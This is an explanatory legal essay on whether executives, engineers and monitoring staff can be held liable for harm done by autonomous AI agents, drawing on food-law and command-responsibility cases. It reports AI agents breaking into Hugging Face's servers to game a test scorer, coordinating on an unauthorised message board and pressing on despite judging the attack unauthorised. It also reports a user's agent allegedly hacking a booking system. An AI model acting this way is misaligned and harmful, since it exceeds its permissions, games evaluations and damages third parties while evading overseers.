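# Holding named individuals liable for harms caused by autonomous AI systems

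## Who could answer for an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions with little or no human approval of each one. When an agent harms someone, a person or a company has to answer for it, because neither English nor American law treats the agent as a legal person. Claims against individuals are harder than claims against companies, which are now familiar. Courts have long punished some executives and military commanders for wrongs that their subordinates committed without orders. It is an open question whether the same reasoning applies to the people who run or oversee AI agents, and whether applying it would prevent any harm.

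A real case arose in July 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several of its models on a very difficult set of hacking problems. The agents taking the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their written reasoning suggests they wanted to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the episode for METR, a group that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning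 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No human told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". For about a week, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found that the intruder was its own agents. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, when it noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or what it meant.

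Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing and the agents' full records, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The two companies then formed a partnership to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. OpenAI paused some of its training and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test run.

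On September 29, the public-interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed intrusions by their own models, but the FBI had not announced an investigation.

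### The people who might answer

The chief executive is the obvious person to hold accountable for an incident of this kind, because they decide how fast the company moves and how much it spends on precautions. But the chief executive of a large developer may know nothing about any given test.

The head of safety, whatever their title, decides which safeguards cover which activities. That choice mattered in July because OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on this test. OpenAI later concluded that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

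The engineer who sets up a test chooses the tasks, the permissions and the time allowed. According to the July record, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the set, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer might have to explain why the agents had no safe way to give up, although OpenAI only worked out afterwards how much this mattered.

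Another candidate is the person on monitoring duty, the overseer in the narrowest sense, who is assigned to watch the system and step in. In July that person would have had little to watch. OpenAI has since defined the job more clearly. For the most severe alerts, it expects a responder to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will probably shorten the next incident. It also makes the responder much easier to blame than an executive who approved a budget, because the responder has a written duty, a deadline and a record of when they were paged.

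When an agent is in ordinary use, the customer could also answer for its actions. "Developer" usually means the company that builds a system, and "deployer" means the organisation or person that puts it to use. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. Unlike anyone at OpenAI, the user wanted the result his agent produced, but he had not asked for a hack.

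Plaintiffs have begun to name individuals as defendants. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) lists OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and ten unnamed employees. In a civil suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold Altman personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. Plaintiffs can name anyone in a complaint, so these cases don't yet show what courts will accept.

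### Why companies usually pay first

An employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and has the money and insurance to pay damages, so an injured party gains little by also suing the employee. A plaintiff can also often show that a company was careless without identifying who was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the event alone. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with companies that host or deploy their models bearing a share.

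Developers are still not easy to hold liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is no settled standard of careful practice yet. English law may place more of the liability on the user. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a law firm's summary of an expert statement on English law, reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

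The consequences for an individual depend on whether the case is civil or criminal. In a civil case, the injured party sues for compensation or a court order and has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. An executive who loses may never pay, because companies commonly indemnify their people, covering their legal costs and damages. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted person can be sent to prison, but a company cannot. Slabe adds that damages "only move money between two parties", whereas a conviction condemns the conduct. Under the Australian workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe helped to introduce, when negligence causes a death, the employer faces fines in the tens of millions and its officers face up to 25 years in prison.

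Under regulatory law, an agency such as a financial or aviation regulator can fine an individual, suspend their licence or bar them from the industry, usually on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Losing a licence may well be worse than the fine for someone in mid-career.

### Strict, vicarious and supervisory liability

Strict liability needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. If a new toaster catches fire because of a defect and burns its owner, the manufacturer owes compensation however careful it was. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group, issued a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* interprets it to mean that strict liability for defective products probably matters for AI only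 where the AI is part of a physical product. Slabe describes a much broader proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, so that developers would pay for the damage no matter what precautions they took.

Vicarious liability makes one person or company answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist, for example, the employer pays even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver properly. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce rejects vicarious liability for an AI agent's actions under English law because a tool is not a person, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses the tool badly. American criminal law has a similar difficulty, because it attributes a crime to a corporation only if a human employee committed it. To fix this,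 Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own wherever the company controls the system and benefits from it.

Supervisory liability falls on a superior who fails to prevent or respond to wrongs by people under their authority. If a care home manager hears repeated complaints that a nurse is hitting residents and does nothing, the manager is liable for that failure to act. Unlike the delivery company, which pays without having done anything wrong, the manager is at fault. Two doctrines of this general kind matter most for people who oversee agents. Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain regulatory offences, even if the officer knew nothing of them. Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes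 by subordinates under the commander's effective control, which means the material ability to do either.

### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes, and some civil wrongs, also require a particular state of mind. Lawyers call it *mens rea*, a guilty mind. The states form a ladder, and a case can turn on how low a rung the offence accepts. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, has four rungs: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts add wilful blindness, which they usually treat as a form of knowledge. Take an engineer who starts a hacking test in which the agents go on to break into another company:

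- **Intent (or purpose):** she wants the agents to break in.
- **Knowledge:** she has no wish for it, but is practically certain that they will.
- **Wilful blindness:** she strongly suspects it and stays away from the logs so as not to find out.
- **Recklessness:** she is aware of a serious risk and runs the test anyway, without a good enough reason.
- **Negligence:** the risk never crosses her mind, though it would have occurred to a reasonably careful person in her job. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a civil claim. Criminal offences that reach this low usually require a gross departure from proper care.

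Strict liability lies below the ladder altogether.

People who disagree about the July incident often have different levels of fault in mind. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reported that Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Intention is the highest level of fault, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI had it. The LASST complaint, as quoted by Lotz, alleges the next level down, that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In the same ABC News report, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to the owner of a tiger who puts no lock on the cage. Such an owner doesn't mean the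 tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could, which is recklessness, or negligence if the owner simply forgot the lock.

OpenAI's published account is mostly relevant to these lower levels of fault. The signs that a team saw in late May could support a charge of recklessness, but only against people who saw them, understood them and had a say in whether testing continued. It is unclear whether anyone meets all three conditions.

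### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described this kind of situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A machine's manufacturer or operator is ordinarily held responsible for what the machine does, which makes sense as long as they can predict and control it. But the makers of a machine that learns did not write the rules it ends up following, and in principle they cannot predict its behaviour. If it is wrong to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control, then harm will sometimes occur for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Society could stop using such machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic. Otherwise, he concludes, it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

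In the July transcripts, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. If a human hacker had written that, it would be good evidence that the hacker knew the attack was unauthorized. But no court can convict the agent, and no one has shown that anyone at OpenAI had the same thought.

Many lawyers think Matthias overstated the gap. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, which applies the taskforce's statement to the Hugging Face incident, holds that "autonomy does not create a liability vacuum", since courts will still ask about duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care. The tiger example supports this view, because the owner can be liable without being able to predict which way the tiger will jump, as long as the general danger was plain. California has gone further with a statute that bars defendants from escaping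 liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

However, the taskforce accepts that gaps may emerge in proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions, the Law Gazette reported. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises the possibility that "no natural or legal person is liable", in a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes. The paper also raises the difficulty of proving knowledge.

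More importantly, the reassurance is mainly about compensation, which a company can provide. Damages against OpenAI would close the gap for a victim without proof that any one employee foresaw or controlled enough to deserve punishment. Matthias seems content to target companies. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, the philosopher said that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

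Holding a named individual liable is a different remedy, and whether it is a good one depends on three questions. The first is whether existing doctrines fit when the subordinate is a machine that no court can punish. The second is whether personal liability makes people take more care or mostly leads them to protect themselves. The third is whether liability falls on someone who had the power, information and resources to prevent the harm, or on a scapegoat who had none of these while the people who could have prevented it go free.

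## Judgments against executives for their employees' offences

American food and drug law makes it a crime to ship an adulterated or mislabelled product, even if nobody involved knew anything was wrong with it. The responsible corporate officer doctrine grew out of that rule. Since the crime required no guilty mind, courts needed another way to decide who in a company had committed it.

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged Dotterweich and the company with three counts of shipping misbranded or adulterated drugs. They offered no proof that Dotterweich knew about the adulterated drugs or helped to ship them. The jury convicted him but could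 not agree about the company. A federal appeals court reversed his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company, unless the company was a mere front. The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four.

Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people. If those people were immune, a fine on the company would amount to what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for illegal business. The offence therefore covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the unlawful shipment. Frankfurter thought it "too treacherous" to define that group and left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, with judges and juries as a check. Dotterweich paid $500 on each count and served 60 days' probation.

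The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls and a hole that a rodent had chewed in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. Park consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, was told that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem, and took no further action. When the inspectors came back in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still had signs of rodents.

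Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive than his staff were already doing. He had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates", as the president of a company that size generally must. But he admitted under cross-examination that largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

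An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury could convict without finding any "wrongful action" by Park himself. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the conviction, six to three. It also approved the use of the 1970 letter as evidence, since the letter had put Park on notice that he could not rely on his system of delegation.

### The test and the defence of powerlessness

To convict an officer after *Park*, the prosecution has to prove three things:

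1. **An offence by the company.** Acme kept food where rodents could reach it, and that was enough. The jury need not convict the company too, as Dotterweich learned.
2. **The officer's authority.** The officer's position must have carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly. A title alone does not prove this. Acme's bylaws gave Park "general and active supervision" of the business, and he conceded that sanitation was among the things he answered for.
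3. **A failure to use it.** The officer did not prevent or correct the violation. The prosecution does not have to show that he took part in it or knew of it.

An officer can argue in his defence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence for this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court added that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". Park never asked the trial judge to put this defence to the jury, so the justices did not have to rule on it, but a footnote suggests they would have rejected it. They wrote that even if no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, that would not show that he was unable to deal with elementary sanitary violations in 16 warehouses.

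The opinion is less clear about how much fault the officer must have. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the test involves "some measure of blameworthiness", yet the prosecution has a sufficient case once it shows that the officer had authority and failed to use it. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the majority's standard, which he read as negligence, but dissented because he thought the instructions had in effect told the jury to convict Park if it found him guilty. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, which could have settled the point, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the change.

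### Prison for contaminated eggs

The uncertainty about fault mattered little while officers were paying fines of a few hundred dollars, but the two men who appealed in the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) faced jail. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa producer with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006 to 2010, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once and never held any back from sale. The government estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill in 2010. Inspectors found manure piled to the rafters of one building, rodents in the laying areas, and salmonella in the eggs at about 39 times the national rate.

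Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They said in their plea agreements that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales had they known. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids imprisoning someone for an offence that others committed without his knowledge.

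Each of the three appeal judges wrote a separate opinion. Judge Diana Murphy upheld the sentences. In her view, the doctrine holds an officer liable for his own failure to prevent the violation, so it is not vicarious liability. She reasoned that due process allows a crime without a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended it. Three months for a misdemeanour met those conditions, and she added that the DeCosters had been negligent.

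Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because of that negligence, which he thought *Park* requires. Judge Arlen Beam dissented, pointing out that the government had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew of the contaminated eggs, that the federal rule requiring tests took effect only in July 2010, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to jail. Business groups had made a similar argument. *United States v. DeCoster*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the litigation, notes that the Supreme Court has never approved imprisonment based on strict liability. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

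Two of the three judges therefore had serious doubts about jailing an officer for his position alone. Authority and a failure to use it are probably enough for a fine, but anyone seeking a prison sentence would be wise to prove carelessness as well.

People have objected to punishment without fault since the doctrine began. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, wrote that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention and no knowledge of the wrong. He thought a negligent manager might properly answer to the company and its shareholders, which is roughly what directors' civil duty of oversight covers, but should not be convicted of a crime unless Congress had clearly authorised it.

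The courts reply that officers are better placed than the public to bear the risk. People who buy food and drugs cannot inspect the warehouse or test the pills, and are "largely beyond self-protection", in Frankfurter's phrase. Officers can at least find out what conditions are like, and Burger added in *Park* that they took their positions voluntarily. This is a good argument for requiring great care from officers, but a weaker one for convicting an officer who took such care. The powerlessness defence is the only protection that *Park* clearly offers such an officer.

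### Where prosecutors use the doctrine

The doctrine still applies mainly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also covers medical devices. A first offence without fraud carries up to a year in prison and, under a general sentencing statute, a fine of up to $100,000 for an individual. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly allow prosecutors to charge a "responsible corporate officer", but crimes under those two acts generally require at least negligence, so prosecutors cannot rely on an executive's position and a bad outcome alone.

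Food prosecutions of any kind are rare. In *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, Marler, a lawyer who has spent more than 30 years suing food companies, lists 18 prosecutions and counts 12 people who served federal prison time over food in that period. The government estimates that contaminated food kills 3,000 people a year. The Eighth Circuit cited two cases before the DeCosters' in which officers received prison sentences without proof of knowledge or intent. In one, a company president was sentenced to three months over adulterated eggs, and an appeals court upheld the sentence in 1943. The other, a Pennsylvania case from 2011, led to a nine-month sentence. Marler writes that, as far as the public record shows, nobody has gone to prison on that basis since the DeCosters.

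The case of Eric and Ryan Jensen, whose cantaloupes killed 33 people in a listeria outbreak, is the purest use of *Park* on the list. The government had no evidence that the brothers knew of the contamination, and they got five years' probation, beginning with six months of home detention. A sales manager who passed off cheap imported fish as local species went to prison for eight months, though the fish made nobody ill. Marler concludes that the death toll matters less to prosecutors than whether they can prove that somebody lied.

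Johnson's *United States v. Winslow* presents the 2025 guilty pleas of three executives at Magellan Diagnostics, a medical device company, as a continuation of the *Park* doctrine. The company had concealed a malfunction that made its tests report too little lead in patients' blood. But all three pleaded guilty to felonies. The chief executive's plea rested on her knowledge of the malfunctions, and the head of quality assurance admitted making false statements to the FDA. The number of "*Park* cases" depends heavily on whether prosecutions like these are included. That may be why *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses*, by lawyers at the firm Hogan Lovells, describes the doctrine as in regular use over the past decade.

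### The 2025 executive order and its aftermath

Federal policy has since turned against strict-liability crimes. *Executive Order 14294* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 9, 2025, describes them as "generally disfavored". It directs prosecutors to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful, and tells agencies to consider civil penalties for the rest. New regulations that create strict-liability crimes must now go through an extra White House review. Immigration, national security and defence are exempt.

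The order may not cover Park's offence, because it defines a criminal regulatory offence as a federal regulation with a criminal penalty, and the food and drug misdemeanour is in a statute. In *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), the Department of Justice listed only 62 such offences of its own and explained that it mostly enforces crimes enacted by Congress. It also said prosecutors would weigh the harm, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge or licence, and signs that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) listed 14 FDA offences, seven of them strict liability, and said it would evaluate alternatives to strict-liability prosecution where appropriate. Marler has asked the attorney general to state in writing that the food misdemeanour falls outside the order.

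Prosecutors' actions since the order are hard to attribute to it alone. On September 30, 2025, the Justice Department closed the branch that had brought most of these cases, but news outlets had reported the plan in April, before the order, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Consumer Branch's End Leaves FDA Litigation Questions*. ProPublica reported that the department had also begun closing pending criminal cases of many kinds at a record pace early that year. A new unit took over 23 of the branch's prosecutors. Prosecutors still use the misdemeanour, at least against companies. Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty to it in May 2026 over a fatal listeria outbreak.

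The most prominent case prosecutors have dropped was against Abbott, whose Michigan factory made infant formula. FDA inspectors found dangerous bacteria there in 2022 after reports of sick babies, though the agency never established a definite link between the formula and the illnesses. Henderson (2026), in *Trump Admin Stopped Criminal Charges Against Abbott Nutrition for Infant Formula Illnesses*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that prosecutors had considered charging at least one individual. A department spokesperson confirmed that the case was closed and said the department "does not believe in regulation by prosecution".

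Henderson connects the decision to the executive order, but the order doesn't explain it very well. Schiff's *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Abbott Labs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the head of the criminal division wanted to charge Abbott executives with conspiring to defraud the United States. That crime requires intent, and the order still prioritises prosecuting deliberate violations. If the report is right, the retreat extends well beyond strict liability. In July 2025, lawyers at McGuireWoods had predicted that prosecutors might instead bring more felony charges in cases where they would once have negotiated a misdemeanour plea.

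### Fitting the doctrine to AI agents

Executives can be held liable in this way even when there is no human culprit, a gap that defeats many other theories of liability for AI. Rats contaminated Acme's food and bacteria contaminated the DeCosters' eggs, and the courts did not have to find that anyone intended the contamination. If an AI agent that managed a food warehouse cancelled the pest control, the company's president would be in much the same position as Park, Acme's president.

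The doctrine could therefore get around the difficulty of proving intent or knowledge. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's instruction was lawful and very general, so it is hard to show that he intended or knew of the copying, and he may have had no practical ability to supervise it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the system's autonomy thus protects the people around it from liability. For a strict-liability offence, the prosecution would not have to prove foresight or intent, but it would still have to prove that the defendant had the power to prevent the copying.

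The larger obstacle is that few strict-liability offences cover what AI agents do. Criminal copyright infringement must be wilful, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires intentional or knowing conduct. So when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no obvious offence for an OpenAI officer to have failed to prevent, unless a human at OpenAI had the necessary state of mind. Slabe concludes that no existing crime squarely fits the incident and proposes a new one for companies.

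For now, the doctrine applies to AI mainly where the product already falls under food and drug law. The head of a company that sells faulty diagnostic software could face the misdemeanour charge if the software counts as an adulterated or misbranded medical device. No comparable offence covers the head of a company whose AI agent empties a stranger's bank account. Congress could create one, but courts tolerate crimes that require no guilty mind when the penalties are modest. A strict-liability felony carrying years in prison would be open to the constitutional challenge that the DeCosters narrowly lost.

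If Congress made it a misdemeanour for a company to let its AI agent enter someone else's computer without permission, and required no proof of intent, prosecutors would still have to show who had the authority to prevent the intrusion. Nobody can fully specify how a model will behave, but Park had authority over the system for keeping rats out even though he couldn't specify how they would behave. In July 2026 the equivalent decisions at OpenAI were whether the test had a route to the internet, which permissions the agents had, and whether the company's monitoring programs covered the test. Several people might have had authority over at least one of these decisions, and the Court said in *Park* that more than one person could be liable.

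The same legal test could also reach quite junior staff. An employee on monitoring duty who can pause a test has the authority to correct a violation promptly, even with no say over the test's design. Prosecutors have charged people below the top executives before. After a salmonella outbreak in breakfast cereal, they charged the quality assurance director of the factory that made it, who admitted directing subordinates to withhold information from the customer. He had done something wrong himself, but under *Park* a monitor who simply missed an alert could also be liable. The *Park* test doesn't require prosecutors to start with whoever had the most power.

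Whether powerlessness would be a defence depends on how a court describes the violation. If the violation is the specific way the agent broke in, almost everyone was powerless, because nobody could have predicted it. If the violation is having run the agent at all, anyone who chose to run it could have prevented the violation by leaving it switched off. The warehouse footnote in *Park* suggests an intermediate reading, in which a court could accept that no executive can control each action of 1,200 agents and still ask whether the executive could have cut off their internet access or monitored them. The defence would then protect an engineer who asked for monitoring and was refused, but not the executive who refused it.

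Liability is hardest to decide when a company takes every precaution known to its industry and its agents still escape. Burger wrote that officers must implement measures that "will insure that violations will not occur", and a strict judge could take him literally. Jack and Peter DeCoster had already eliminated salmonella from their egg farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, so the court could point to a remedy that worked. Developers know how to isolate a test from the internet, but they have no comparably reliable remedy for a model that looks for ways around its restrictions.

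This only partly weakens the courts' answer to the fairness objection. The public is at least as helpless against AI agents as it is against contaminated eggs. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's test and no warning of it. But the courts' answer also assumes that the officer can prevent the harm with reasonable care. That is true when the problem is a missing monitor or an open network connection, but much less clear when nobody yet knows how to prevent the failure and the only sure precaution is not to use the agent.

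Some advocates of personal liability for AI executives would not go as far as *Park*. Tsetis (2026), who now invests in AI companies, writes in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that the prospect of personal liability "kept me awake at night" during almost a decade of running a hair-supplement company. He would punish leaders for releasing systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfunding or ignoring their safety teams, or hiding problems, but not for every failure. Punishing such conduct is easier to defend than convicting someone for their position and a bad outcome, but for much of it prosecutors would again have to prove what the executive knew.

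## Judgments against commanders, and whether an AI agent can be a subordinate

An AI agent, unlike a rat in a warehouse, has instructions it can disobey, so one that breaks into someone else's computers is more like a soldier who ignores the rules than a pest. Several scholars have therefore turned to command responsibility. But the doctrine developed in human armies, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine can be a subordinate.

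### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines for the last eleven months of the Second World War. After he surrendered, American prosecutors listed 123 atrocities by his troops. The first was a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, and it had more than 25,000 victims. The prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing in his duty to control his men and thereby permitting their crimes, but did not allege that he had ordered or committed any of them. A commission of five American officers heard 286 witnesses, convicted him in December 1945 and sentenced him to hang.

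The U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene in *In re Yamashita* (1946). A majority held that the charge described a violation of the law of war, but did not weigh the evidence. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that the law could hardly protect civilians and prisoners if a commander could go unpunished for neglecting to protect them. A commander therefore had to take the measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances. In a footnote, Stone cited a 1901 military ruling that an officer could not be guilty of failing to prevent a murder unless he had "the power to prevent" it, which is close to the defence of powerlessness in *Park*.

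This limit did little to help Yamashita. The commission accepted that his troops were badly trained, supplied and disciplined, that his communications were weak, and that the American advance had been overpowering. It still found that he had not done what the circumstances required, and the Court let that finding stand. One dissenting opinion, extracted on the history website PHDN, objected that the majority never expressly said whether Yamashita had to know of the crimes. The case is good authority that commanders have a duty to control their troops, but it gives little guidance on how much a commander who is losing control must do.

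Half a century later, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. The judges applied this test to Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998 they convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, as a superior. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because the prosecution had not proved that he had authority over the camp and its guards. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that courts now treat formal rank as creating only a presumption of control, which evidence can rebut, and do not count influence as control, however strong it is.

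Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the current version of the rule. The prosecution must show that forces under the accused's effective control committed one of the court's crimes, such as a war crime or genocide, and that the accused knew or should have known of the crimes. The test of knowledge is more lenient for civilian superiors. The prosecution must also show that the accused failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within their power to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities, in the wording reprinted in International Law Reports' *Prosecutor v. Bemba*.

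Article 28 also requires the crimes to result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Judges have disagreed about how close this causal link must be and whether the prosecution needs to prove one at all. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it.

There is also disagreement about what the commander is guilty of. Under Article 28, a commander is responsible for the subordinates' crimes, so a general whose troops murder civilians is convicted of murder. The Yugoslavia tribunal later held in *Halilović* that the commander is guilty only of his own failure to act, though the court treats that failure more seriously when the crimes are graver. This difference matters for machines because it is easier to blame a person for neglecting a duty than to find a crime that a machine has committed.

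### Bemba and the remote commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of the Congo (MLC), a Congolese armed group. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight a rebellion, and over the next five months the troops murdered, raped and pillaged. The ICC's trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba in March 2016. According to a comment on the ICC Forum, a website for legal debate, it was the court's first command responsibility case and he received 18 years in prison.

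The trial judges found that Bemba had extensive control. He had the final say over decisions, controlled the MLC's money, could convene courts-martial and eventually ordered the troops home. In response to reports of crimes, he set up inquiries, corresponded with the United Nations representative in the country and, by his own account, asked its prime minister for an international investigation. The judges thought these efforts inadequate and believed he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image.

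In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two because of the measures he had taken. They did not rule that he lacked control. In the majority's judgment, the ICC (2018) emphasised that Article 28 does not impose strict liability. A commander need not take every conceivable measure. He may weigh costs and benefits and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify a specific measure that was available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. Comparing the crimes with a list of things he might have done is not enough.

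The majority decided that the trial judges had not done this properly. They had paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate in a foreign country, where Bemba's investigators depended on local authorities for access to civilians. They had also ignored his letter to the prime minister, which the prosecution had not contested, and given his motives too much weight. A wish to protect his troops' reputation did not make an inquiry any less reasonable. The majority added, in a passage that *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) reproduces, that a commander who sets up an independent inquiry must not interfere with its work, and that shortfalls in that work are not enough to condemn him.

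Many lawyers disliked the result. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argued that the words "all" and "necessary" imply high expectations and that the majority had set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could shirk their duties by staying far away, and notes that the trial judges did consider Bemba's distance from his troops. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* adds that motives can be relevant to whether a measure was reasonable. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, as they explained in an opinion published with the judgment (ICC, 2018).

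The majority seems right to insist on a specific, feasible measure, and that requirement would protect the overseer of an AI system from a prosecutor who simply lists every known safeguard. Its treatment of distance is less convincing, since two of Bemba's own missions had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. Distance also matters less for software, because an overseer can usually read an agent's logs and stop its processes remotely, whereas Bemba needed a foreign government's help to reach witnesses. The overseer's position becomes more like Bemba's once an agent has put its code on somebody else's servers.

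In the Hugging Face incident, the most obvious candidate for a specific measure is running the monitoring programs that OpenAI had but did not use on the test. An executive could answer that monitoring every test costs money and slows research. *Bemba* allows that reasoning, but it helps only if the executive chose a cheaper measure that could reasonably have been expected to work.

### The case for treating a weapon as a subordinate

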